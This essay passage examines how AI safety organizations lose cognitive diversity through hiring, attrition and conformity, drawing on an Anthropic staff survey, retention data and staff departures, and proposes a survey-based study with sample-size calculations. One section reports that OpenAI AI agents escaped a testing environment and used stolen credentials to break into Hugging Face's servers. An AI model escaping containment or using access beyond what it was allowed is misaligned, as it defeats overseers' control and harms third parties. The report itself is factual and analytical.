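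We don't know how much cognitive diversity these filters remove in total. To find out, an organization would have to record how applicants reason about risk, then compare those it hires with those it rejects. MATS's risk ranking comes closest, but it covers a single question and is used to select fellows rather than staff. It also doesn't show whether an applicant disagreed for a good reason or guessed.

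## Who stays, who changes and who leaves in AI safety

Organizations ask applicants what they believe, but they seldom ask again after hiring them, or at least seldom publish the answers. The main exception is a survey by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. Anthropic is a large commercial developer, not a safety charity, but people worried about AI risk founded it.

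### What Anthropic's staff expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

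According to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Anthropic polled staff in every department over four days in August 2026 and got 1,334 responses. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

The 52-point gap could have several causes. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to apply to Anthropic, interviewers may prefer them, and skeptics who get in may leave sooner. Staff may know things that the public doesn't, or they may have picked up their colleagues' expectations. The staff who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The survey cannot separate these causes because it recorded what staff believed in August, not what they believed when they applied or started work. It also compared staff with all adults, but a comparison with rejected applicants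 would be more informative about hiring.

The employees who responded may well have been the more enthusiastic ones, but that is very unlikely to account for the whole gap between staff and the public. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If it had 5,000 in August, about 27% of them responded. For the share of all staff who expected a Nobel-level discovery to be as low as the public's 39%, only 20% of those who didn't respond could have expected one.

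The two surveys also treated uncertainty differently. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, while staff could only skip a question. The researchers left out the "don't know" answers. Counting them all as "no" would lower the public's figure to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

Slow persuasion cannot explain most of the gap either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have worked there for less than about nine months. If the same was true of the survey's respondents, at least 82% of the recent recruits must have expected a Nobel-level discovery, even if every longer-serving respondent did. These recruits either arrived with that belief or acquired it within months.

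They may have acquired some of it that quickly. A Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. Beliefs could change fastest in the first few months, as newcomers' email style did in the study by Srivastava and colleagues.

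Knowledge is another plausible cause. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cut the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. According to Park, the researchers think the two groups have had different experience of what AI can do. Staff who build the models may also have seen what unreleased ones can do. A skeptic who joined and changed her mind after seeing the same things would have had a good reason. But the two groups agreed fairly closely about AI's present abilities, so the staff's extra knowledge would have to be about how fast those abilities are improving.

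Among the public, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery also rose, from 39% to 44% by late September, when Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults. If a recruit's expectations rose over the same month, her colleagues may not have been the cause.

Part of the gap probably comes from the occupation rather than from Anthropic. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reports that AI experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The questions behind the two gaps differ too much for us to subtract one from the other. But in the personality studies, too, some of the resemblance between colleagues came from doing the same kind of work.

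Agreement on one question doesn't mean Anthropic's staff think alike in general. They were split almost evenly on whether AI will be able to do 80% of their own work. The survey was about capabilities and the economy, and the public-health official might answer as everyone else did. She would be more likely to differ on which harms matter most and what to do about them.

Changes in Anthropic's hiring could help or hurt her. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. That should favor an experienced person from another field. However, judgment is harder to test than programming, and in Van den Steen's model a manager treats agreement with the manager's own beliefs as a sign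 of good judgment.

### How many people stay

Anthropic also keeps more of its recruits than its main rivals, according to SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives SignalFire's figures for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The last column below converts them into a constant yearly rate.

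| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, but many of them could not yet have stayed for two years, so TechRepublic's description is more plausible. Either way, these people joined Anthropic when it was small, and the thousands it has hired since may leave at a different rate.

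If later recruits do leave at a similar rate, selective attrition explains only a modest part of the survey result. Suppose 20% of a group of recruits left within two years, all of them skeptical about a Nobel-level discovery, and 91% of those who stayed expected one. Then 73% of the original group (0.91 × 0.80) must already have expected one, still far above the public's 39%.

More recent data compare hires with departures, a slightly different measure. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki, a British data company, of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

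The ratio of hires to departures depends on hiring as much as on leaving. If two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, although they are equally good at keeping people. A company's growth rate can be used to convert the ratio into a departure rate. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022. With 22 hires for every departure, the company gains a net 21 people per departure, so yearly departures are about 7% of the staff at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21). For OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, the figure is about 21%. These estimates are rough because they combine an average growth rate over several years with a ratio for one year, but SignalFire ranked the two companies in the same order.

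Growth can also explain the short median tenure at Anthropic. A staff that grows by 152% a year doubles in about nine months, so half its members would have been there for less than nine months even if nobody left.

No nonprofit AI safety organization seems to have published a comparable retention figure, and one year's figure from a small organization would not be very informative anyway. If each of 30 employees has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, between one and five will leave in most years, so retention could be 97% one year and 83% the next by chance alone.

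Good retention figures don't show that an organization tolerates difference. Suppose three organizations each hire 100 people and count them again two years later. In the first, 20 of the recruits think differently, 10% of each group leaves every year, and nobody converts. The second hires the same mix but has the exit and conversion rates of the 100-person organization described earlier. The third has the same rates as the first but filters applicants so strictly that only two recruits think differently.

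| Organization | Recruits who think differently | Recruits still employed | Still employed and still thinking differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied hiring, equal exit | 20 | 81 | 16 |
| Varied hiring, unequal exit and conversion | 20 | 78 | 9 |
| Strict filtering | 2 | 81 | 2 |

The first and third organizations would report identical retention. The second has lost more than half of the cognitive diversity it hired, but its retention is only three percentage points lower, hardly more than the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Strict filtering can even raise retention, because the employer hires no misfits who might later leave.

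### Why people say they leave

Public departures help explain why people leave, but they can't show how often people leave. If a company of 5,000 loses 10% of its staff in a year, 500 people leave, and newspapers may report on five of them. People who leave over a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who leave because their partner has found a job in another city.

Seven people who had left OpenAI, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said Dario Amodei had also clashed personally with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

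OpenAI lost more safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned that May, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

Anthropic had a similar critic in Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, saying that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, but now that the company is so large, someone who joined because of that culture may find that most colleagues joined for other reasons.

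Something similar seems to have happened at Google DeepMind, for reasons that have little to do with safety. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab but then had to build products for Google. The company had also made it harder to publish research. These people could have become misfits without changing, like the senior employees in Baron and colleagues' study of Silicon Valley firms.

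Zeki also compared the specialties of people who left Google DeepMind over the past year with those of people who joined. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the leavers and 15.6% of the joiners. This is one of the few published comparisons of what leavers and joiners know. It shows that the mix of knowledge changed, but testing for selective attrition would require comparing the leavers with the people who stayed.

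Interviews can reach people whose departures never make the news. For *After the Offer*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI interviewed people from minority groups across the AI field in several countries, along with managers and diversity leaders. The minority interviewees often gave mismatched values as a main reason for leaving or wanting to leave. Many had joined to do some good and to develop professionally, and were disappointed when their employers did not put either first, despite claiming to. They also mentioned prejudice and a lack of career support.

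Schneider would have expected the mismatch in values. But in these accounts, the employers said they shared the employees' values and failed to act on them, so screening applicants more strictly for stated values would not have helped. An AI safety organization could make the same mistake by telling the public-health official that it wants her perspective and then never changing a plan because of it.

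Some interviewees said that colleagues dismissed their attempts to bring in other perspectives as lacking rigor or as a distraction from the product. People who were already in the minority did most of the work of making teams more inclusive, and their employers usually did not reward them for it. The official could end up in the same position if colleagues ask her to comment on the public-health side of every project and her manager then judges her only on her own projects. Interviewees were uniformly positive about employee groups in which people in a similar position supported and mentored one another, although these groups took a lot of time.

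The study is about ethnicity, gender, sexuality, disability and immigration status, and most of it concerns AI companies in general. Someone with an unusual way of reasoning but an ordinary background would avoid much of the prejudice it describes. The study also didn't interview other employees, so we can't tell whether they leave over values just as often.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

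OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported the dismissals on October 2. A week later, both sides had given public accounts, which *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers.

OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say publicly what they had done.

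Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from all three, Balesni worked on OpenAI's promises to keep its AI systems open to human monitoring, and he removed sensitive information from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

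These accounts conflict about the motive, and no public evidence so far settles which is right. Each side has an interest in being believed. Both accounts may be true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something he thinks safety requires, and a company can enforce a sensible rule more strictly against people who are causing it trouble.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that the company had encouraged people to speak freely and disagree openly about safety, and that they feared its internal and external communications about the dismissals had chilled that culture. If they are right, some of the people who kept their jobs have stopped voicing disagreement.

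Whether this happens depends less on OpenAI's actual motive than on what the remaining staff believe it was. If they accept the company's explanation, they may take more care with documents and argue as much as before. If they suspect that the three lost their jobs for being awkward, they will be more careful about what they say, even if the suspicion is wrong. If they can't tell what the rules allow, the safe course is to tell outside evaluators less than is permitted.

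Suppose 50 researchers have doubts about a decision, and each has a 60% chance of voicing them, so that 30 speak up. If the company dismisses three of the 50 and nothing else changes, about 28 speak up. If the dismissals also lower everyone else's chance to 40%, only about 19 do. Most of that drop would come from researchers who still work there. These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no published survey of how freely OpenAI's staff spoke before and after.

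The three disagreed with OpenAI, at least by their own account, about what a safety researcher should be free to tell people outside the company. There is no sign that they reasoned about AI in an unusual way, and none of them fits Schneider's picture of a misfit who chooses to leave.

Published cases in which someone at an AI safety organization objects, stays and changes the decision are hard to find. Such cases may be common but go unreported. A reporter can confirm a resignation, but a manager who drops a plan after a colleague objects has no reason to announce it, and the colleague may not be allowed to. Google DeepMind's safety team, as noted earlier, says that any member can raise an objection and be heard. A list of plans the team changed because of such objections would be more informative, but neither DeepMind's team nor any similar team appears to have published one.

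### When leavers go elsewhere

When people leave an organization, it can become more uniform while the field becomes more varied. Suppose 20 of an organization's 100 people think differently from the rest, and ten of those 20 leave to start their own organization. The minority falls from 20% to 11% of the original organization. But the field has lost nobody, and it now has an organization that can act on a view the other 80 people used to outvote.

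Anthropic is the obvious example. It had a safety team before it had a product, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants AI companies to compete on safety. Its founders could hardly have tested that idea as a minority inside OpenAI.

Others think the difference has not lasted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler also left to help start a new organization, Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. An organization that judges AI developers adds a different kind of variety to the field than another AI developer would.

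A new organization that recruits from the same pool as everyone else can lose its distinctive mix of views as it grows. Suppose ten founders hire 90 people from a pool in which 20% think as they do. The founders' view then has 28 supporters out of 100. If they keep hiring this way until the staff reaches 1,000, it has 208, or 21%, almost the same share as in the pool. The founders can prevent this by hiring only people who agree with them, but the new organization will then stay different from the old one while becoming uniform, as Schneider predicted.

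People also move between AI companies. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire expected some of this because Anthropic was new and fashionable and Google DeepMind had a larger staff. In Zeki's more recent data, 60% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Such moves may sort people by outlook, if those most worried about safety gather at one company. They may also make the companies more alike, because each ends up with staff trained by the others. Neither dataset includes what the people who moved believed.

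People who leave may also return before long. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that several people left the company the following January, including a researcher who was heading to OpenAI. Thinking Machines isn't a safety organization, but a small safety group could lose people to a large employer in the same way.

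Funding can limit variety before a new organization opens. Someone who leaves a safety nonprofit because her colleagues reject her approach will probably apply to the funders who support those colleagues. If the funders share those colleagues' view of what is promising, she may get no grant, or get one for a project that resembles what she left. Cremer made a similar complaint about the leaders of effective altruism. A commercial start-up can go to other investors, but they will expect a product, which may push it to do what its competitors do.

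Even organizations that differ can correct one another only if they are in contact, as the groups were in the simulation by Fang and colleagues. METR's investigation at OpenAI provided such contact by letting people with another employer examine what had gone wrong. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. An employer whose staff have grown alike depends more on such outsiders, and on employees who feel free to talk to them.

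## How an organization could measure the loss

An AI safety organization could measure how much of the cognitive diversity it hired remains by asking recruits the same kinds of questions before they start work and again over the next two years. The first round would have to come before they start because nobody can later reconstruct what a recruit believed when she applied.

### What to ask, and when

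The easiest answers to compare are probabilities on dated questions, such as the chance that an AI agent will pass a particular test by the end of next year. The best questions are those that people with different outlooks disagree on. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. Two colleagues who disagree could draft an organization's questions in the same way.

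Recruits would also rank ten research priorities. Ten priorities form 45 pairs, so if the public-health official and a colleague order 18 of the pairs differently, they disagree on 40%. Her average disagreement with all her colleagues measures how unusual her priorities are.

Finally, each recruit would write an analysis of a standard problem, such as a flawed safety plan, and later analyze a different one. Half the recruits could start with plan A and the other half with plan B, so that a difference in difficulty between the plans isn't mistaken for a change in the recruits.

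Applicants would answer the questions when they apply, and recruits would answer them again after accepting the offer but before their first day. The organization would repeat the questions at 6, 12 and 24 months, and when someone leaves.

Existing staff should answer too, because a gap can close through changes in their views as well as the new hire's. If the official starts at 20% on some question and her colleagues average 60%, and everyone says 50% two years later, she has moved 30 points and their average has moved 10.

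Some beliefs would have changed even outside the organization, so it should also keep surveying a group of rejected applicants who had passed its skills test. An outside panel could provide another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel of AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public has again answered a question it first answered in summer 2025. An organization that asked its staff the panel's questions could see whether their views changed in the same way as the panel's, which Anthropic's single survey of its staff could not show.

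### Separating selection, departure, conversion and silence

Suppose 400 applicants pass the skills test over several years, and the organization hires 100 of them. Of those hires, 20 leave within 24 months of starting. All 400 applicants gave a probability that AI will contribute to a certain kind of accident by a certain date. The table uses invented data to show how widely their answers were spread.

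| Group | People | When they answered | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | At application | 25 |
| All recruits | 100 | Before starting | 20 |
| Recruits who later left | 20 | Before starting | 27 |
| Recruits who stayed | 80 | Before starting | 18 |
| Recruits who stayed | 80 | At 24 months | 13.5 |

Selection reduced the spread from 25 points to 20, or by 20%, assuming recruits' answers didn't change between applying and starting. Those who later left had more varied views at the start than those who stayed, so their departure reduced the spread from 20 to 18, or by 10%. The views of the 80 who stayed then converged, reducing the spread from 18 to 13.5, or by 25%. Overall, the spread fell by 46% (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54).

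An organization that compared only its recruits' first answers with its current staff's would see the spread fall from 20 to 13.5, but couldn't tell how much of the fall came from people leaving. Working there also doesn't account for all of the 25% fall in the stayers' spread. If the spread among rejected applicants fell by 10% over the same two years, the stayers' spread ended about 17% lower than it would have been outside (0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 0.83).

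The averages matter as well as the spread. If everyone who left had given low probabilities, their answers might be no more varied than the stayers', but the organization would have lost its skeptics.

*Organizational Socialization Among New Graduate Nurses* shows another way to measure departure and change together. It groups new nurses by how well they had adjusted, then follows them for about ten months to see who changed groups and who resigned. An AI safety organization could group recruits by outlook instead, but it should start earlier than this study, which first surveyed the nurses after eight weeks of supervised work.

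To measure silence, an organization could ask staff before some real decisions to write down privately whether they support the proposal, then have an observer note who speaks for or against it. Suppose 30 of the 80 stayers privately oppose a proposal and 12 of them say so, while 35 of the 50 supporters speak in favor. Some opponents may have kept quiet because a colleague had already made their point, but so may some supporters. If opponents had spoken as often as supporters (70%), 21 would have objected, nine more than actually did.

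An organization that followed only its most unusual recruits would tend to overestimate conversion. Everyone's answers vary a little from day to day, and people who give extreme answers one day tend to give less extreme ones the next. If answers given a week apart have a correlation of 0.8, people who were two standard deviations from the average the first time will be about 1.6 away the second time, so a fifth of their difference will seem to have disappeared before anyone has tried to persuade them. Asking recruits twice before they start would show how large this effect is.

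### Learning or conformity

The invented figures would be the same whether the 80 people who stayed had all studied good evidence about accidents or had all deferred to the founder.

Experiments have found convergence both with and without gains in accuracy. Lorenz (2011) found that social influence made a group's answers less diverse without making them more accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports an online experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones. An organization where everyone listens to the same two people therefore has more reason to distrust its own agreement.

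Questions whose answers later become known can help distinguish the two. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three recruits give probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and a year later all three say 70%. Their average score improves from 0.31 to 0.09 if the event happens, but worsens to 0.49 if it doesn't.

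But people's average score can improve even if nobody learns anything. If the same three recruits had all moved to 50%, their average score would have improved from 0.31 to 0.25 whatever the outcome. The average of their forecasts would still have been 50%, and its score would still have been 0.25. The organization should therefore check whether both the individual forecasts and the group's average forecast have become more accurate.

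Later forecasts also benefit from later news, so a fairer test would compare forecasts that long-serving staff and new recruits make on the same question on the same day. If the long-serving staff's average forecast is consistently better, they have probably learned something. If it is no better but their forecasts are much more alike than the recruits', conformity is more likely.

This takes many forecasting questions, most of which should resolve within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* had outcomes for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, about three years after people made their forecasts. Proven forecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on those 38, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. So a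 newcomer who moves toward the experts' view has not necessarily become more accurate.

Ten questions about one AI model's progress also provide less evidence than ten independent questions, because one surprise could settle them all. Even with enough good questions, staff could get better at forecasting test scores while their views on the long-term risks they care about most become more alike and less accurate.

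### How many people the study needs

In these calculations, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The study should also have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size, known as its power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.842.

The calculations for changes in spread also assume that answers follow a normal distribution. Percentages often bunch up near 0 and 100, so it is better to convert each probability p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before analyzing it. Even then, a few extreme answers can cause ordinary tests of spread to falsely indicate a change.

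To compare two separate groups, such as recruits and rejected applicants, take the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations. Senior, Gosby and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of variance*, give its sampling variance as 1/(2(n₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(n₂ − 1)), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With n people in each group, this simplifies to 1/(n − 1). If R is the ratio to be detected, the number needed in each group is

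n = 1 + (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln R)²

For a 20% fall, R is 0.8 and n is about 160. The formula can be checked against an example in Stata's *power twovariances*, a manual for statistical software, about bags of potato chips from two factories. By the manual's more exact method, detecting a 25% difference in the standard deviation of the bags' weights takes 97 bags from each factory, and the formula gives 96.

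Measuring the same people twice takes fewer of them. Viechtbauer (2018), in *measure="CVR" in escalc*, noted that the calculation must then allow for the correlation between the two sets of answers. For normal data and a correlation of r, the sampling variance becomes (1 − r²)/(n − 1), so

n = 1 + (1 − r²) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln R)²

If r is 0.7, about 80 people are enough to detect a 20% fall. If it is only 0.5, the study needs about 120.

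For departures, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 20% of people who think differently and 10% of everyone else leave each year, the required sample size is (0.990 + 0.421)² / 0.01, or about 200 people in each group. Someone must decide who counts as thinking differently before anyone knows who has left.

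The groups are unlikely to be equal in size. If only a fifth of recruits think differently, the study needs about 115 of them and 460 others. Following everyone for two years reduces those numbers to about 63 and 252, because at the same yearly rates 36% of one group and 19% of the other will have left.

Most AI safety organizations employ fewer than 50 people, so few could run this study alone. The study needs 80 people who have answered twice, and Hickey and colleagues advise dividing the number needed by the proportion expected to remain. If 20% of recruits leave within two years and a quarter of the rest don't answer, 60% remain, so the study must start with about 133 recruits. An organization that hires ten people a year would take about 13 years to recruit them.

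Several organizations could pool their results. An organization with 20 people who answered twice has only about a 27% chance of detecting a 20% fall in spread. Pooling results from five such organizations raises the chance to about 86%, if the fall is the same in each.

Researchers should measure the change inside each organization before combining the results. If they pooled everyone's answers first, five organizations could each become uniform around a different view while the overall spread hardly changed. Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, recommend the log ratio of standard deviations for questions about absolute spread, and point out that researchers can calculate it from summary figures. When the same people answer twice, each organization would need to share only the two standard deviations, the number of people and the correlation between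 their first and second answers, without sharing any individual's answers.

Departures in a pooled sample are not all independent, because one bad manager can drive four people out of the same organization in a year. The real study would therefore need somewhat more people than these formulas give, and preferably more organizations.

### Privacy, missing answers and vocabulary

If a team of 12 includes one former public-health official, removing her name from her answers will not hide who gave them. If she thinks her manager will read them, she may answer as cautiously in private as she does in meetings, and the organization will mistake her caution for a change in her views. An outside researcher should collect the answers, keep the list that links each person's earlier and later answers, and report results only for groups of perhaps ten or more.

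Even group averages can reveal an individual's answer. Suppose ten recruits gave an average probability of 50% before starting. One leaves, and the organization reports that the nine who stayed had averaged 45% at the start. The ten answers add up to 500 and the nine to 405, so the person who left must have said 95%. Since the study depends on comparing leavers with stayers, the organization should wait until several people have left before publishing these figures.

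Applicants might disguise their views for a different reason, to get the job. If they say what they guess the employer believes, they will look more alike than they are, and the study will underestimate how much difference selection removes. The outside researcher could promise that interviewers will never see the answers, though some applicants won't believe it. The second set of answers, which recruits give after accepting the offer, provides a check. If those answers are more varied than the same recruits' first answers, many of them were probably disguising their views when they applied.

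People who leave may not answer an exit survey, particularly if they are angry or need a reference. The study can still measure selective attrition, because it has their answers from before they started, but it can't show whether they had changed their minds or stopped voicing their views before they left. An outside researcher could ask them again six months later, when they may have less to fear.

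Many of those who stay will also stop answering the survey. In *Development, predictors, and effects of trainees' organizational identification during their first year*, a survey of people starting vocational training, the number of respondents fell from 241 at three months to 126 at nine months. If people who disagree with their colleagues stop first, the remaining answers will look more alike even if nobody has changed. The organization can check for this by comparing the first answers of people who kept responding with those of people who stopped. The adjustment for dropouts that Hickey and colleagues describe makes up only for the lost numbers, because it assumes that people drop out at random.

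The written analyses are the hardest part to score. Counting shared words would mostly measure whether recruits had learned the local vocabulary, much as the email studies measured writing style. Raters from outside the organization should record which harms each writer considered, what the writer assumed, and what evidence would change the writer's conclusion. The raters should not know who wrote each analysis or when.

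Before relying on the raters, the organization could test them by having an editor replace "exposure routes" with "threat models" and "early cases" with "warning shots" in the official's first analysis, without changing the argument. If the raters rate the reasoning in the edited version as closer to that of the rest of the staff, they are scoring her vocabulary.
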